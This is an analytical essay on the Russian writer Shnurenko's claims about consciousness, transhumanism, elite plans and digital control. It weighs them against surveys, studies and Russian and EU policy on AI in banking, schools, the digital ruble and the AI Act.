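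Shnurenko also misses the point of a passage he quotes from Dennett. In it, Dennett tells readers that they have no authority over what is happening inside them, only over what seems to be happening, and that scientists grant them "dictatorial" power over their account of how things seem. Shnurenko presents this as scientists cutting away the inconvenient part of the mind. Dennett's method might leave something out, as Shnurenko believes, but it takes people's reports of how things seem as data and then looks for what causes them.

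The doctrine is much less popular than Shnurenko suggests when he calls it perhaps the most fashionable of our time. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers in 2020, about 4.5 per cent favoured eliminativism about consciousness, the option closest to denying consciousness. Around 22 per cent favoured dualism, which holds that mind is something more than matter. Shnurenko's own paper has had little visible effect on this debate. PhilArchive lists no citations of it, though such indexes often miss work in Russian.

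### What the builders believe

In his account of transhumanism, Shnurenko argues that builders who think people are machines build systems that treat them as machines, and that the rich pay for this because predictable people are easier to manage. He calls the people behind this "Schwab technocrats", after Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, who popularised the phrase "fourth industrial revolution". He says they see no essential difference between mind and matter because both can be turned into digital data.

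Academic writers make related connections. Ksenia Nazarenko (2025), in a Russian philosophy journal, ties the spread of transhumanism to the same industrial revolution, and Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, studies it alongside advanced capitalism. The movement also has links to the industry. Ray Kurzweil, whom Shnurenko calls an evangelist of transhumanism, joined Google in 2012.

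But transhumanism is hard to reconcile with the denial of consciousness. Someone who hopes to live forever by copying their mind onto a computer usually wants their experience to continue, and would have little reason to pay for the copy if they thought there was no experience to save. Chalmers believes that consciousness is real, that physics alone cannot explain it, and that machines could have it.

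Shnurenko bases his view of AI's builders on his impression that about 99 per cent of the developers he has met think people are machines. That figure depends on whom he met and how he put the question. "People are machines" can also mean very different things. An engineer may mean only that the brain obeys the laws of physics, which many doctors also believe without treating their patients as machines.

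The closest survey found more varied views. In 2024 Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median answer was 1 per cent for 2024, 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100. The researchers were not asked whether people are machines, so these figures cannot replace Shnurenko's 99 per cent. But most of them evidently thought that existing chatbots could hold a conversation without experiencing anything, which is quite different from treating a person and a program as the same kind of thing.

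Even if Shnurenko's figure were right, it might explain little. At a social network that lives on advertising, an engineer who believes in the soul would face the same targets as a materialist. Dennett, the most famous "denier" on Shnurenko's list, also fits the theory poorly, because his philosophy of mind did not make him indifferent to what machines do to people. In 2023 he called for laws against "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass themselves off as human, because he thought they could destroy human freedom.

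### Castes, and whether the elites are free

Shnurenko also claims that elites want to sort people into castes by their genes and by algorithms. The 2020 paper does not mention castes, and the only source he cites there for the elite's intentions is Schwab's 2016 book on the fourth industrial revolution. Shnurenko infers from the book a plan to conquer the "last frontier" of the human body, brain and consciousness. Schwab, who was well connected, certainly expected technology to enter the body, and he was enthusiastic about much of it. But he also warned that the revolution could "robotize" humanity and rob people of their heart and soul, which is close to what Shnurenko fears. Schwab's book is weak evidence of a plan to rank people.

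The danger deserves attention whether or not anyone is planning it. Andrei Medushevsky (2024), a professor at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, asks whether posthumanism is a new ideology of domination, and he includes genetic engineering and "neo-eugenics" among the ways it would transform people. American companies already sell genetic scores for embryos to parents who can afford them. The effect so far is modest. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, though companies have since advertised larger gains. A hereditary caste would require far larger differences, repeated over generations, or a society that treated small differences as large ones.

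Sorting by algorithm has gone further. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system that took nationality into account, and officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Families lost homes and savings because officials wanted to catch fraud and trusted a score. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The harm did not require anyone to want a caste system, so someone looking for hidden planners could easily have missed it.

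The caste claim is also hard to reconcile with Shnurenko's own view of elites. To sort humanity into castes, elites must know what they want and be able to get it. Yet he writes in the 2020 paper that the technocrats' plan makes the technocrats themselves unfree, and his argument about hacked humans applies to them too, since they use the same phones and read the same feeds as everyone else. He also says that elites miscalculated after 1991, when they took the fall of communism for the end of history.

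He could try to reconcile the two by saying that elites gain from a system whose competitive pressures they can't resist. But then he would have to give up the claim that there is a master plan, because people who profit from a process have not necessarily designed it. The choice matters in practice because exposing and removing a small group might stop a plan the group is carrying out, but if competition is driving everyone, their replacements would soon do much the same. Only rules that bind all the competitors would help in that case.

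## Russian digitalisation, the bans he wants and the Russian debate

Shnurenko blames global financiers for the direction of AI, but he also criticises Russian officials and companies. In the 2022 interview he says that they see the risks of AI only as a matter of computer security, copy American platforms and treat ethics as a ritual. These charges are easier to test than his account of the elites, because the people he criticises run known institutions and often speak in public.

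### Officials, companies and Sberbank

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is majority state-owned and one of the country's main AI developers. Its head, German Gref, sometimes discusses AI as a security matter. He told the upper house of parliament that AI in the bank's cybersecurity centre analyses billions of events every day, according to TASS's *Sberbank more often exposed to hacker attacks than European institutions, says CEO*. Gref also said that fraudsters nearly always use AI in their attacks.

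Russians have good reason to worry about data security. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Personal data of 90% of adult Russians publicly available due to leaks* (2024) reports that Gref's deputy Stanislav Kuznetsov said that year that about 90 per cent of adults had some personal data in the public domain. The data leaked mainly from online shops and medical institutions.

But a secure system can still treat people badly, for example if a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan. In February 2026 Gref said that AI was making 99.9 per cent of Sberbank's decisions about individual customers and about 75 per cent of those about companies, according to Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026). He also said that losses were 60 per cent lower than with manual work. That figure measures how well the system serves the bank. It doesn't show how many reliable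 customers the software turned away, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Gref also announced in November 2025 that Sberbank would lay off 20 per cent of its employees by the end of the year, after using AI to detect "inefficient" workers. The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025* (2025) also quotes him calling AI "an extremely expensive toy", on which the bank spends about $1 billion a year. The layoffs are good evidence for Shnurenko's complaint that talk of security leaves out the main risks. They are weaker evidence for his digital Leviathan, since a named chief executive can be held responsible.

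In the interview Shnurenko recalls, with some doubt, Gref saying that Europe had harmed itself with its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. There seems to be no public record of Gref saying this, though others did. About six weeks after the law took effect, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vandermeersch, 2018), an opinion column by the head of a Belgian trade association, argued that Europe was "shooting itself in the foot". Shnurenko was right to express doubt, and the interview alone is not enough evidence to attribute the remark to Gref.

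Shnurenko doesn't accept that Europe has fallen behind. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, is more worried. In a speech covered in PPC Land's *Former ECB chief demands GDPR cuts and AI Act pause*, he argued that the GDPR creates too much legal uncertainty for developers who train AI on large datasets. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Europe does trail the United States and China in AI, but it already had few large internet companies before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so the law can explain only part of the gap.

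The charge that ethics is a ritual has some support. In October 2021, five months before the interview, Sberbank, Yandex and other large Russian companies signed a voluntary national code of AI ethics that carries no penalties. Such a code can still influence engineers who take it seriously, but a customer wronged by an algorithm can't use it to get a decision reversed.

Shnurenko is only partly right that Russians copy American platforms. The social network VK began as a close imitation of Facebook, but Yandex launched its search engine in 1997, a year before Google became a company. Max, the messenger the state now favours, looks more like China's WeChat, which combines messages with payments and public services. In October 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko suggested that AI could threaten the existence of digital platforms because it would let users settle their business without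 intermediaries (CNews, 2026). If he is right, Russia has been copying something that may soon be obsolete. But the AI assistant would itself be an intermediary, and Shnurenko could fairly ask who owns it.

### Individual learning paths in schools

An individual learning path is a sequence of lessons for one pupil. In the digital version, software records the pupil's answers, estimates what they have mastered and chooses or recommends the next task. Sberbank's charitable foundation helped to develop a school platform for personalised learning. Shnurenko calls such paths totalitarian and says they are technically unworkable.

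These two objections are hard to reconcile, because software that can't work out what a child needs is unlikely to be able to mould the child. He could rightly reply that a bad system does more harm when nobody can refuse it. A wrong estimate at age ten could keep a pupil out of advanced mathematics at fifteen. Whether this happens depends on ordinary rules, such as whether a teacher can overrule the software and how long the school keeps the records.

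"Unworkable" is too strong. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian tested adaptive software in Delhi with 619 pupils, some of whom won free places at after-school centres in a lottery. The software set tasks at each pupil's actual level, which was often several years below their school grade. After four and a half months, the winners were ahead of the others by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi, which are large gains for so short a time. The centres also taught pupils in small groups, so the software may not account for all of the gains. Choosing exercises in two subjects is also much easier than planning a child's whole education.

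Chatbots that answer any question give Shnurenko a better argument. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. The study is some of the most direct evidence for his claim that people can lose the ability to think for themselves, but it also suggests that much of the harm depends on how the software is designed.

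The Russian scientist Yuri Chekhovich takes a similarly practical view. In *Общество готовых ответов* ("A Society of Ready-Made Answers"), an opinion piece for the newspaper Izvestia, Chekhovich (2026) discusses how to make AI amplify human intelligence and support education. Shnurenko would recognise the danger described in the title, but Chekhovich sees it as a reason to change how schools use AI.

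### Cryptocurrencies and the digital ruble

Shnurenko's views on digital money are much harder to establish. His publisher doesn't identify the articles he wrote as Cyril Gilson, and it is one of his comic characters who claims that the CIA sent cryptocurrency to Russia. Neither shows whether he supports or opposes Bitcoin. Iztok-Zapad lists decentralisation among his academic interests, and cryptocurrencies are the best-known attempt at decentralised money, with many computers keeping a shared record of payments instead of a central bank.

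Russia's experience suggests that such money won't necessarily weaken the state. Conway, Treiblmaier and Mkrtchyan describe in *Blockchain Statecraft* how Moscow tried to ban Bitcoin in 2014 as a "monetary surrogate" and later adopted cryptocurrency to get around Western sanctions. A payment network that no government controls is also useful to a government under sanctions.

The digital ruble is an electronic form of Russia's currency, issued by the central bank. It exists alongside cash and the money in bank accounts. People open a digital account on the central bank's platform, usually through their ordinary bank's app. The money is a direct claim on the central bank, so it would survive the failure of a commercial bank, but it earns no interest. Each unit has a unique identifier, which the Bank of Russia compares to the number on a banknote.

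In *Can the Digital Ruble Shield Russia From Western Sanctions?* (2024), Alexandra Prokopenko wrote that the digital ruble could offer an alternative to SWIFT, the international payment system that has cut Russia off, but was a long way from mainstream use. The mass launch came on 1 September 2026. Shortly beforehand, RT (2026) reported that all 12 of the country's systemically important banks were ready to offer accounts. Retail chains with yearly revenue above 120 million rubles had to accept the currency first, with smaller sellers to follow, according to BFM (2026). Three weeks after the launch, the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, told President Putin that it had gone to plan, Vedomosti (2026) reported, which means the system was running but not necessarily that many people were using it.

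There seems to be no dated statement by Shnurenko on the digital ruble, but in one respect it plainly fits his general warning about control. ForkLog's *Digital ruble mentioned in documentary on Russia's financial history* reports that Finance Minister Anton Siluanov has praised central bank digital currency because it is "under the control of the central bank" and traceable, and that he is interested in using it for government spending. Tracing can stop a contractor from stealing the budget for a road, but it could also let officials follow a political opponent's donations.

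The rules give less support to the idea that the currency already controls people. Individuals don't have to use it, and they can still use cash and ordinary accounts. The central bank has said it will not restrict what people buy. The Russian state also doesn't need a new currency to put pressure on its opponents, since it can already freeze the bank accounts of people it lists as extremists. The digital ruble does give one state institution a single record of payments, where such records used to be spread among many banks. The risk that Shnurenko fears would grow considerably if the government made people take pensions or wages in digital rubles, or if cash became hard to use.

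### What he would ban

Shnurenko wants decentralised networks, data rights like those in Europe, and bans comparable to the one on human cloning. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people see the data an organisation holds about them, correct it and, in some cases, have it erased. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

Russian law already contains much of this on paper. In *Сравнительный анализ GDPR и Российского законодательства* ("A Comparative Analysis of the GDPR and Russian Legislation"), written for the state bank VTB, E. V. Kalashnikova (2018) judged the two definitions of personal data equivalent after taking account of Russian regulators and courts. The Russian law also forbids purely automated decisions with legal consequences unless the person consents in writing or another federal law allows them. A bank that lets AI decide about nearly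 all its customers can comply by adding a consent form to the application. So copying more of the European text would change little unless customers could refuse consent and still get a loan.

Europe's rights also depend on courts that can rule against the state. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolai Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this violated his rights. The ruling had little force in Russia, because the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled the country in March 2022.

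His comparison with cloning is weaker than it sounds. No binding worldwide ban on human cloning exists. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against it has no legal force, and many countries voted against the declaration or abstained. Russia has a moratorium, and the United States has no federal ban. Existing restrictions have held mainly because cloning a person would be dangerous and difficult and would bring little profit. AI is profitable and has military uses, and anyone can copy a finished program, so a government restricting AI would have to rely much more on inspection and punishment.

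Shnurenko doesn't specify what the bans would cover. "AI" would be far too broad, since it would include spam filters and the software that reads medical scans. A ban on strong AI would be odd coming from someone who believes it is impossible. His own argument points towards banning particular uses, which is what the European Union did in its AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the prohibited practices. Several of them match his concerns:

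| Practice the EU bans or restricts | Related concern of Shnurenko's | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation and deception | The hacked human | That the system distorted people's choices and caused significant harm, or was likely to |
| Social scoring | Castes sorted by algorithm | That a score led to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Emotion recognition at work and in schools | Technology that takes over people's emotions | That the system infers feelings, with no medical or safety reason |
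| Live face recognition by police in public places | State digitalisation | That police used it outside the narrow exceptions |

The ban on manipulation is the closest to his central idea and the hardest to enforce. An inspector can find a camera that reads emotions, but to show that a news feed distorted someone's choices, they would need the company's data and probably an experiment. Shnurenko adds that the hacked person still feels in control. If so, victims would not complain, which would make enforcement even harder.

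The Russian government would be the obvious enforcer of Shnurenko's bans, but it is also a leading user of the technology. He would need an independent regulator and courts willing to stop the security services, and passing the bans would not create them. Enforcement abroad is also difficult. Sergei Kuznetsov, head of the department of data analysis and AI at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, said in October 2026 that the threats from AI were real but that effective international control would be extremely hard to establish (RT, 2026).

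His remedies also conflict with one another. Decentralised networks make it harder for one company or ministry to control everybody, but for the same reason they make a ban harder to enforce. They can also conflict with the right to erase data. On a blockchain, the kind of shared record that Bitcoin uses, thousands of computers keep copies so that nobody can delete an entry. Shnurenko could resolve some of this by specifying that he wants decentralisation for personal messages and strong regulation for banks and police.

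### Shnurenko among Russian voices

The philosopher Vladimir Kutyrev, a professor in Nizhny Novgorod, is the closest match for Shnurenko among Russian academics. In *О взаимодействии света и тьмы в технонаучной реальности* ("On the Interaction of Light and Darkness in Technoscientific Reality"), Kutyrev (2019) argues that digital technology is displacing the world of bodies and things in which humans evolved. He writes that people once used "virtual" to mean unreal, then spoke of virtual reality as a second reality, and that advanced theorists now treat it as the true one and things as its by-products. Like Shnurenko, he draws on Marx and attacks Derrida. He accepts Marx's principle that being determines consciousness and adds that "non-being" determines it too, so people who surround themselves with information turn their minds into information.

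In his best image, Kutyrev contrasts scientists with radiation workers, who put on protective suits and wash before they go home. Scientists who spend their days among quantum states or data take no such precautions, he says, and carry the laws of those worlds back into ordinary life. This explains the same change that Shnurenko attributes to "technocrats", but it is more plausible because it doesn't require a plan or financiers. It is also harder to test, and Kutyrev's constant wordplay adds to the difficulty. Shnurenko's 2020 paper defends consciousness against people who would reduce it to matter, whereas Kutyrev objects to reducing matter itself to information.

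Kutyrev says that everyone who wants to preserve humanity is now a "traditionalist". In Russia the word awkwardly recalls official rhetoric. NeMoskva's *Is it possible to get rid of electronic surveillance?* (2024) notes that the authorities talk a great deal about traditional values while using advanced digital technology to control citizens, especially opponents of the war in Ukraine. Its guests include the data journalist Dada Lindell and Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society. Fear of digital control therefore unites people who agree on little else. ForkLog's *'Computer-Hitler' Makes a Bid for Power* (2026) describes how claims about a coming global digital dictatorship have spread from the fringe to leading investigative journalists.

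Viktor Levashov and Oksana Grebnyak are more optimistic. Their 2025 article *На пороге цифровой цивилизации* ("On the Threshold of Digital Civilisation"), which also uses a national survey, treats digital civilisation as a natural stage in the evolution of the biosphere. They take this idea from Vladimir Vernadsky, the Soviet geochemist who thought that human reason was becoming a geological force. Shnurenko is arguing against this old Russian tradition of optimism about science as well as against Silicon Valley.

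Russian specialists quoted in autumn 2026 disagreed with each other about as much as with him. According to RuNews24 (2026), Alexander Kugaevskikh of ITMO University in St Petersburg said that AI could already form strategies and outdo people in breadth of knowledge, but that humanity was still far from handing it full control of complex systems. Прайм's *Искусственного интеллекта не существует, заявил IT-эксперт* (2026) ("Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist, Says IT Expert") quoted Ilya Korneychuk as saying that AI does not exist and shows no sign of appearing soon. Given what AI had achieved in mathematics by then, his statement is defensible only as a claim about the word "intelligence". One of Shnurenko's comic academics takes the same position, which Korneychuk holds seriously.

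State policy is moving away from the bans he wants. In May 2026 Nabiullina said the financial sector preferred "soft regulation" of AI, and VTB's head, Andrei Kostin, called for "maximally liberal legislation", as Interfax reported. Kostin regretted what he saw as Russia's liking for extreme restrictions. Their preference is unsurprising, since both lead institutions that Shnurenko would want the law to restrain, but they have far more influence on the law than he does.

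Shnurenko also said in 2022 that most Russians trust AI, and he was narrowly right. Russia's national AI strategy, as revised in 2024, puts the share of citizens who trusted AI in 2022 at 55 per cent and sets a target of at least 80 per cent by 2030. The 2022 figure is limited evidence, since a person can trust AI to translate a menu and still object when it refuses them a mortgage. The target supports his complaint about officials better than the poll does, because the government can meet it through advertising. If the government wanted AI to deserve trust, it would set targets for errors and successful appeals.

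Shnurenko has received little published criticism. Independent reviews of his books are hard to find, and most of the available praise comes from his publisher or an endorsement it printed. This may mean that specialists don't take him seriously, or that they haven't read him. Either way, few people have publicly checked his facts.

Some writers, however, have argued against fear of AI in general, without Shnurenko in mind. L. A. Ashkinazi put one such argument in the title of a 2025 paper, *Искусственный – это естественно, или против артифобии* ("The Artificial Is Natural, or Against Artiphobia"). People have always lived with things they made, and many of those things once looked like threats to the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. People probably did lose some skill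 at memorising, but they gained libraries. The comparison should reassure people about AI as a tool for finding and storing knowledge. It is less reassuring about the systems that worry Shnurenko most, because unlike books, they change what they show people according to what held earlier users' attention.
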